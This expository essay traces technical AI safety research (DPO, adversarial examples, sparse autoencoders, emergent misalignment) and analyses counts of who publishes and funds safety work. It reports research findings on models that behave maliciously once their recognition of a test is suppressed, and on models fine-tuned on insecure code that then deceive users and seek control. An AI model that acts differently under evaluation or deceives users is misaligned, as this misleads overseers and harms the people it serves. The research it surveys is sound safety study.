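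*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning used in RLHF. The researchers derived their method, DPO, from the mathematics of RLHF. All of them worked at Stanford, and one also had a post at CZ Biohub, a nonprofit research institute.

RLHF tries to earn a high reward without letting the model drift too far from where it started, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen. Take a single prompt. Let *s*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, *t*(*y*) the probability that the trained model gives it, and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training tries to maximise:

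average of *r*(*y*) − *β* × average of log(*t*(*y*) / *s*(*y*))

Both averages are over answers from the trained model, and the logarithms are natural. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

The best possible model, *b*, turns out to be the starting model with each probability scaled up or down according to the reward:

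*b*(*y*) = *s*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *s*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards of 1 and 0. If *β* is 1, the best model gives the better answer 73% of the time. If *β* is 0.1, the penalty for drift is small, and the best model gives the better answer over 99.99% of the time.

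Solving this equation for the reward gives:

*r*(*y*) = *β* × log(*b*(*y*) / *s*(*y*)) + *β* × log *Z*

Substituting this reward into the original objective gives *β* × log *Z* minus *β* times the divergence between *t* and *b*. Training cannot change *Z*, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens only when *t* equals *b*, so *b* is the best model.

In practice, nobody can calculate *Z*, because a language model can produce far too many different answers. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ answer the same prompt, they have the same *Z*, so it cancels:

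*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂) = *β* × [log(*b*(*y*₁) / *s*(*y*₁)) − log(*b*(*y*₂) / *s*(*y*₂))]

DPO puts the model in training, *t*, in place of *b*, and calls the right-hand side the margin. It then adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−margin))]

Suppose *β* is 0.1 and a person prefers answer 1. Training has made answer 1 about 7.4 times as probable as it was at the start, a log-ratio of +2, and answer 2 about 0.37 times as probable, a log-ratio of −1. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)), or 0.3, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.854. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and makes a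 larger adjustment for pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. On summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the DPO model's version over a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with its usual algorithm, PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence was weaker for dialogue, where the Stanford group used a PPO model trained by others and found no settings at which that model beat Pythia-2.8B, an open model with no training on preferences. Because DPO was much simpler to run, it did not need a large advantage over PPO to be worth using.

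Even this result depended on companies' data and models. Anthropic had released the 170,000 dialogues, OpenAI's researchers had collected the preferences about summaries, and most of the evaluation used GPT-4 as the judge.

Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024, and Ai2 used it for OLMo 3 in 2025. Outsiders don't know how much the leading closed laboratories rely on DPO. Many developers now combine training on preferences with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers who draw on voting theory dispute the usual assumption in DPO and RLHF that everyone's choices are evidence of one shared reward.

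### Inputs that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered how easily this works on image-recognition networks. Three of the seven researchers worked at Google, and the others were at New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook.

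"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. The search found a change that people could hardly see for every picture tested. AlexNet, the Toronto network, labelled one set of altered photographs as ostriches. Poor picture quality had little to do with these failures. When random noise made handwritten digits hard for people to read, a network still got about half of them right, but much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

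Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks. In one test, 20% of the digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one, while random noise about one and a half times as strong never did. An attacker can therefore prepare an input on one model and use it against another whose weights are secret.

Ian Goodfellow, the Montreal member of the team, had moved to Google by the end of 2014. There, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they mostly add up their inputs in a linear way. In a picture of 10,000 pixels that all count equally towards a label, shifting every pixel by a thousandth of its range, always in the direction that helps the wrong label, has ten times the effect of changing one pixel from black to white. The explanation led them to a fast way of producing adversarial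 examples, which they used as extra training data.

A group at MIT turned this practice into a precise goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fixed a set of changes that an attacker may make, such as altering each pixel by no more than a certain amount. They then chose the network's weights, *w*, to solve:

minimise over *w*: average of [maximum over allowed changes *δ* of *L*(*w*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

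Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. The maximum represents an attacker looking for the most damaging change to each picture, and the minimum represents the developer adjusting the weights to do well even on the altered pictures. Training alternates between these two steps. This form of problem goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, decades before anyone applied it to neural networks.

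If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network. But nobody can check every change to a picture, so the MIT group used a search that starts from a random change and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the loss. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on several pictures and found that the highest losses were all similar, which is good evidence, though not proof, that they were not missing much higher ones.

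Mądry and colleagues' best network recognised handwritten digits with 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, accuracy was only 46%, rising to 64% when the attacker could not see the network's weights. They concluded that secure networks were within reach, which was optimistic given the CIFAR10 results, and published a challenge for others to attack theirs.

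Robust networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, and the attacker's search slows training. If the search takes ten steps, each training step requires roughly eleven times as much computation.

Developers now use a looser form of adversarial training in ordinary safety work on language models. They look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards and train the model to refuse them. The MIT formula is hard to apply directly to this problem because it requires a defined set of allowed changes to the input, such as a limit on how much each pixel can change, and developers cannot list every way of rewording a request.

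### Finding the concepts inside a model

When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Studying what makes each neuron respond often fails to explain them, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

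One explanation is superposition, which Anthropic researchers had explored in small artificial models in 2022. On this view, a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are present at once.

The way to separate such features came from research on vision. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who began the work at Cornell University, suggested that the brain represents a scene by activating only a few of a very large number of cells. They wrote a program that learned to rebuild photographs under the same restriction, and the patterns it learned were edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Machine-learning researchers later built this principle into neural networks called sparse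 autoencoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites early versions for images by Coates and Ng at Stanford in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey at Toronto in 2014.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to small language models. They worked at EleutherAI, an open research group, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London. In one set-up, the autoencoder takes an activation of 512 numbers and describes it with 1,024 features, most of them switched off. It then tries to rebuild the original 512 numbers from the features that are on. Training minimises:

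squared rebuilding error + *α* × sum of the feature strengths

The second part pushes the autoencoder toward descriptions with few features. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild it from one feature for each number, with strengths of 3 and 4 that total 7. It could also learn a single feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and use it at strength 5. Both descriptions are exact, but the single feature has the lower penalty. If that combination comes up often in the data, it probably plays a meaningful role in the model's computation.

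To check whether the features made sense, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each one from examples of text that activated it, then predict how strongly it would activate on new text. Each feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the early layers, features scored much higher on average than single neurons, but this advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Even in an early layer, the first five features on their list scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so many remained obscure. Others were very clear, such as one that responded to apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to write the "s" that often follows.

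Anthropic published its own version the following month and credited the independent work. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, smaller than the models Cunningham and colleagues used, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations, compared with about 7 million in one of the independent group's experiments. Anthropic reported that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret, and concluded that "scale really matters". In May 2024 it extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose internals no university could have examined.

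Bricken and colleagues had also tried to train models that never had the problem, and they use a simple example to explain why this failed. Suppose that four features are equally common, that each predicts a different next word, and that the model has one neuron, which can only be on or off. If the neuron detects one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ × log 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Mixing concepts in one neuron improves predictions, so ordinary training encourages it.

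Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes them as a scalable way to break activations into interpretable parts. But the most prominent result of 2026 came from a different tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into words the model might be about to use. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

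The lens measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's chance of producing each word, either next or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts so that the lens would detect a general tendency to produce a word rather than effects specific to one sentence. Given a new activation, the lens lists the words that the activation makes more likely on average. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

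Only a few of these words are strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's answer contained no open sign of scheming, and "fake" or "fictional" when the model seemed to recognise a test. When the researchers removed the signs of recognition, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways the test had missed, which suggests that a model can look safer than it is because it detects the test.

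Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens, apart from some extensions, finds only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and that its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Academic neuroscience supplied the theory behind this work. According to the global neuronal workspace model, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic says in its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this theory inspired much of the research, and the company invited two of the theory's developers to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic was still revising its paper during their discussions in May and June, partly in response to their questions. The academics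 influenced the study, but Anthropic ran it on its own model. Outsiders can apply the lens to models with open weights, and the website Neuronpedia already shows results for some of them.

### When narrow training spoils a model

In 2025, a small team from Truthful AI, a nonprofit, and several universities and other institutions made a surprising safety discovery by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues trained the model on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

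The trained model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as having a harmless educational purpose. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something from the implied intention to harm the user.

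*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication in which training GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment on all six tests. The increase was 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), and 13.4 on the study's own alignment test. Deception may have risen most because handing over flawed code without a warning is itself deceptive.

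OpenAI soon followed up with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which showed the same effect after training on incorrect answers in several other subjects, and after reinforcement learning on models that reason step by step. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after training, and found features that seem to represent kinds of character. An especially influential one, a "toxic persona", made the model behave worse when turned up and better when turned down. It could sometimes be detected before the model's answers showed a problem. A small amount of further training on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

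University researchers have since done similar work without a company's help. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn used sparse autoencoders to study features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought their behavior almost back to normal. The team then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text that activated the same features, and found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model may have learned these characters from ordinary human writing before it was fine-tuned.

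This explanation is popular but not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) discusses it alongside two others: that the model responds to the intention implied by the data, and that the effect comes from the training process itself. The paper also finds that the bad behaviour varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice directly recommend harmful things. A single villainous character would not obviously produce both patterns of behaviour.

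Researchers also disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model types and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found none when researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, on insecure code.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how such experiments can mislead. Its researchers found that a few good examples cured a misaligned model almost instantly, but that this depended largely on a difference in the length of the answers in the training data. Once they evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier papers imply and may partly reflect superficial features of the data. Several groups have produced the effect, so it is probably real, but nobody can yet reliably predict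 which models and data will cause it.

### Which steps needed scale, and which needed an idea?

The table gives a rough judgement of what each step required most.

| Step | Where the researchers worked | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, 2000 | Berkeley | An idea |
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | Google, New York University, Montreal, Facebook | A new experiment |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | Berkeley | An idea |
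| Preference learning with large networks, 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Scale and engineering |
| Min-max adversarial training, 2017 | MIT | An idea and moderate compute |
| DPO, 2023 | Stanford | An idea and companies' data |
| Sparse autoencoders on small language models, 2023 | Independent groups, Anthropic | An old idea in a new place |
| Sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Anthropic | Scale and access |
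| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Truthful AI, universities and others | A new experiment and access |
| Jacobian lens, 2026 | Anthropic | An idea and access |

Companies took the steps that needed the most scale, but they also contributed original ideas. Google's explanation of adversarial examples and Anthropic's research on superposition were cheap enough for a university to have done. Anthropic also introduced constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against principles that people have written, so training needs far fewer human comparisons. University work usually came before company work, but Stanford's DPO simplified a method that companies had already made work at scale.

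Access to companies' models and data was often more important than compute. Betley and colleagues could run their experiment because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o for a fee. Otherwise they would have had to use open models, where the effect has been less consistent. The Stanford group needed preference data that companies had paid for and given away. If companies had withheld their models and data, the researchers could not have run either project as they did, however much compute they had.

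A researcher's employer is also only a rough guide to where an idea came from. Goodfellow worked on adversarial examples at Montreal and then at Google within about a year. Mądry later joined OpenAI. Many of the company researchers had learned their methods at universities, and professors who move to companies take unfinished ideas with them.

This history lists successes and leaves out the hundreds of academic papers that led nowhere, so it cannot show how productive universities are. A reader who looks for university successes will find some whatever the success rate. Suppose academics publish 900 safety ideas, companies publish 100, and one in a hundred from each group proves useful. A list of the useful ideas would have nine from universities and one from companies, even though their success rates were the same.

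Other people would have found some of these ideas without the researchers who get the credit. Two teams published sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other, so the field would have been delayed very little without either team's work. DPO is harder to judge because its formula for the best model was already in earlier papers, but companies had been running the more complicated method for years without publishing the shortcut.

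A fairer test would be to take every AI safety paper from one year, hide the researchers' employers, and ask independent judges which results developers were using five years later. It would still miss methods that laboratories invent and keep secret, and these probably became more common after the leading companies stopped publishing technical details. A count of published ideas from recent years is therefore likely to overstate universities' contribution.

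## Who does AI safety research now, who pays, and what is left out?

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations known for AI safety. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers published about 56,000 papers on AI safety. Both estimates are defensible because they use different definitions of AI safety. The staff count covers organisations that work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, while the paper count covers any research that helps AI systems work without bad side effects, including research on self-driving cars and biased credit scores.

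### Broad and narrow counts

The figure of 56,000 is calculated from *AI safety*, a statistics page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. The page lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author and gives their share of the world total as 21%, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines an AI safety article as one mainly about making AI systems perform their intended functions safely in real conditions. This includes research on robustness, bias, alignment, monitoring and how to explain AI decisions. It excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means, general improvements in accuracy, and most privacy research.

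To identify safety research, ETO's analysts first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. It used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier makes mistakes, and ETO describes its totals as estimates.

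Even on this broad definition, safety is a small part of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that about 2% of AI articles from 2018 to 2023 were on safety, although the number published each year grew by 312% over that period. A rough estimate for 2019 to 2024 is just under 3%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine in those years, about 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in total, compared with 56,000 on safety.

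*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a narrower definition than ETO but reports a larger share. A language model classified all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It put fairness, truthfulness and general explainability in separate categories, and counted 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. ETO's share is lower partly because its total includes papers on every application of AI, while these three conferences mostly publish research on machine learning itself. ETO's data also end earlier.

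*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a forum post, counts about 620 full-time technical researchers and 489 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It lists organisations and estimates their staff numbers from their websites. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

Readers of the post found that its list both undercounts and overcounts safety researchers. One, who works on technical safety at a university, said the list misses many academics who do such work without belonging to a safety organisation. Another, from a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The list also includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice.

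Research on the safety of deployed products and research at particular companies have their own counts, which the table includes for comparison.

| Count | What qualifies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Any research on making AI work as intended without side effects | About 56,000 articles, 2019–2024 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety of advanced AI, at three conferences | 2,328 papers, 2019–2026 |
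| Study of 11 companies and universities | Safety and reliability of generative AI | 1,178 papers, 2020 to March 2025 |
| Map of three companies | Technical work to prevent large-scale accidents or misuse | 80 papers, 2022 to July 2024 |
| *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Staff of organisations known for safety | About 1,100 people, September 2025 |

### Where the researchers work

About half of the researchers at technical organisations in the headcount work at nonprofits and government bodies, about a quarter at companies and about a fifth at universities. These shares are approximate because some groups are hard to classify and the headcount misses many academics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the largest team, with an estimated 50 people, followed by Anthropic and Apart Research with 40 each.

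According to the post, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have only 90 technical safety researchers between them. That may be too low, but nobody outside the companies has a reliable number. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the people in AI focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which could carry a few hundred people.

Universities look much more important in counts of papers. Carnegie Mellon leads ETO's list with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588, while Microsoft has 326. The broad definition also changes which companies appear. ETO's ten most prolific companies include Bosch, which makes car parts, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

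The ranking in the conference count depends on how one credits joint work. The training programme MATS led 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. But Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so company researchers evidently help with many projects that other people lead. MATS and Mila also come out ahead partly because the classifier credited non-corporate organisations more readily.

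### What company researchers publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand and used a language model as a check. They included a paper if it could help developers build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and if it either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked at the company.

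They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. The table compares some of the topics with the conference count, although the two sets of categories do not match exactly. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave so they can test remedies. "Control" means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

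| Topic | Three companies' papers | Safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Companies and conferences neglect several of the same topics, so academics are not simply filling the gaps that companies leave. The figures for control and model organisms are very low partly because much safety research appears only as preprints, reports or blog posts.

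Delaney and colleagues also asked which gaps would last. A company has a reason to do safety research if the results improve its reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback, for example, makes a product much more useful by turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Delaney and colleagues saw no growing incentive for companies to work on three neglected topics: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs. These may progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities.

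IAPS first published the map with 61 papers because faulty code had left some out, and later corrected the count to 80. The corrected count still excludes research that companies keep private, which may include work that would show attackers how to get around their defences. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value. One commenter in a discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* thought that research outside the laboratories had probably produced more safety progress in total, but warned against trying to show this by counting papers.

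### Does research stop when a product is released?

Delaney and colleagues studied research on building safe models. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also looked for research on what happens once people use the models. A chatbot that passes laboratory tests might still, after months of use, give bad medical advice or make a lonely teenager dependent on it.

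The study compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It used papers from OpenAlex, a public database of research, that were published between January 2020 and March 2025 and had terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in their titles or abstracts. Papers added from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites brought the total to 9,439.

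To find the safety papers, they first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half. A language model then read the titles and abstracts of the rest and rejected most of them, leaving 1,178. It gave each of these one of eight labels:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks after deployment, including persuasion and addiction
- ethics and bias
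- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. On this basis, about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers was about safety, compared with one in eight of the universities'.

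Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, while academics did most of the work on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues based their main finding on a keyword search of all the generative AI papers, regardless of the eight labels. The keywords covered eight areas where they thought deployed systems could do serious harm.

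| Area | Academic papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Removing overlaps left 217 academic papers (6% of academic output) and 67 company papers (4% of company output). None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families were already suing Character.AI over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

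Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since the companies that can see how people use their products also have the most to lose, in sales and in court, from publishing evidence of harm. They also blame concern about human extinction, which they say has drawn attention towards what a model might do on its own and away from the products built around it. Neither explanation has been tested. They also treat the two risks as competing concerns, although a person could reasonably worry about both.

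### How well does the finding hold up?

The 4% sounds alarming partly because it is a share of all 1,527 company papers, most of which were not about safety. Nobody would expect a paper on making models faster to discuss copyright. A better comparison would use only the safety papers. Strauss and colleagues report what share of the papers in each area counted as safety research. Combining these shares with the table shows that about 114 of 693 safety papers across both sectors, or roughly one in six, touched on these areas. By this measure, the neglect is much less extreme.

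The keywords also match irrelevant papers and can miss relevant ones. Any abstract containing "financial" counts towards finance, even if it describes a system for predicting share prices, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The published keywords for medicine are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so a study that mentioned only doctors and patients would not match.

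Using a language model to sort papers adds another source of error, and the paper does not report how often the model's labels agreed with a person's. It also identifies the OpenAI model differently in different places, as o3-mini, 4o-mini and o4-mini. Labelling mistakes could matter because each paper received only one label. The model put several studies of flattery and persuasion under alignment, which made deployment research look scarcer in the eight-way comparison. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted those studies separately by keyword.

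They also treated testing and evaluation as mainly pre-deployment work. They checked this using two language models, whose classifications suggested that only 15–35% of these papers dealt substantially with deployed systems, but the models left many papers unclassified.

The results also depend on which institutions were included. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, wrote 63% of the company papers, so "corporate research" is largely Google's. The study did not collect papers from Meta's website. Its data also lacked OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding that paper would have strengthened the finding that companies' alignment research gets the most attention. All six universities are American and strong in computer science. Harvard and Johns Hopkins, which have large medical schools, are not included, so academics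 may do more medical research on AI than the table suggests.

Unpublished work is the hardest problem to correct. Companies monitor their products and change them when something goes wrong, but they rarely write papers about it. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which companies release with new models and which often report tests for persuasion and other risks. Despite the problems with the counting, the study shows that other researchers can learn little from companies' papers about what happens after release, but it cannot show that companies ignore it. University papers covered what happens after release only slightly better, partly because universities lack the data.

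### Is academic safety research undercounted?

The academic who complained about the headcount was making an older argument. Leech (2020) wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* for the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members had funded AI safety partly because so few people seemed to work on it, fewer than 100 worldwide by one 2017 estimate. Leech argued that such estimates missed academics whose work would help with safety, even if they never used the word.

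Research on robustness is an example. An academic may want a vision system to work in fog and have no interest in the long-term risks of AI, but a method that makes systems behave predictably in unfamiliar conditions could help with both. Leech estimated the share of academic AI research that is relevant to the safety of very advanced systems with this formula:

relevant share = (*C* × *O* × *L*) + (*S* × *L*)

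*C* is the share of research that makes AI more capable, and *O* is the part of it that also makes present systems safer. *S* is the share of research aimed directly at the safety of present systems. *L* is the part of all this present-day safety work that will also help with much more advanced AI.

Leech started from about 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI. If we use 90,000 for illustration, and assume that *C* is 90%, *O* is 5%, *S* is 5% and *L* is 10%, the relevant share is 0.95%, or 855 people. Leech assumed that a unit of their work is worth 80% less than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 171 people. A review of the dedicated field in 2019 included about 110 researchers. But if *L* is only 1%, the equivalent falls to 17 people, and the academic contribution looks minor.

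The result is proportional to *L*, which critics dispute. In the replies, a commenter, Buck, argued that alignment probably needs people to focus on it, and that research with another aim will rarely solve the central problems. He thought the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, and two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Buck pointed out that this hardly suggested the two groups were equally productive. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across.

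Other researchers doubt that popular academic topics do much to prevent catastrophe. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores research on robustness to unfamiliar data at 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction. The post calls its scores entirely subjective, but they show that a critic could accept Leech's count of academics and still disagree almost completely about the value of their work.

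Part of the disagreement comes from how Leech divided the field. He counted university centres devoted to AI safety, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as part of the dedicated field rather than academia. He thought about a third of the dedicated field's work took place at universities. An estimate of what universities contribute should include that third, whatever one thinks of *L*.

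Leech also predicted that academics would do more safety research over time, and the conference count supports him. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth has come from people outside the dedicated field, though some of them work at companies. It is unknown whether their papers address the worst risks. The count was going to include a score for each paper's relevance to catastrophe, but this was dropped because language models judged relevance badly and people sometimes disagreed about it.

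The history of the main technical ideas suggests that both sides are partly right. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of choices and Olshausen and Field's research on vision had nothing to do with AI safety. Both became important to it, but only after someone working on a safety problem recognised how to use them. If general research supplies the ideas and focused research combines them, there is no sensible way to credit each with a percentage of the value.

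### Who pays, and on what terms?

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work, and Open Philanthropy is still the most prominent of them. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 conference papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Because it is so much larger than the other philanthropic funders, its view of which risks matter can have a large effect on which projects exist. But about 1,700 of the papers have no link to any safety organisation or funder in the study. University salaries, ordinary research grants or company budgets presumably paid for that work.

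Governments have recently become major funders of alignment research. AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025 and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at £27 million, with a second round to follow. For comparison, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2019 that the world spent less than $50 million a year on AI safety and the worst biological risks combined.

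The Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million each, and its fund averages about £450,000 (roughly $600,000) per project. That can pay for a small university team, but a senior researcher at an AI company can earn more in a year. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* adds that the winners get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. Some academics may value this support as much as the money.

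OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and Australian public bodies also support it. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, AISI oversees the selection of projects, and OpenAI has said that its money will not influence which ones win. Funding research through AISI keeps a company further from the work than a direct grant does.

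If OpenAI keeps to this, it has no veto over individual grants. It can still decline to contribute again, and the fund would suffer from losing a fifth of its budget. The fund supports alignment research, which companies already do a lot of and which improves their products. A company would take a bigger risk by giving the same sum to study whether chatbots harm their users.

Companies have more power when academics need their data. Strauss and colleagues say that partnerships with universities typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval to publish. They give no examples, so it is hard to know how common such terms are. But approving publication gives a company more control than helping to choose who gets a grant, because the company can see the results before it decides.

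### Slow careers in a fast field

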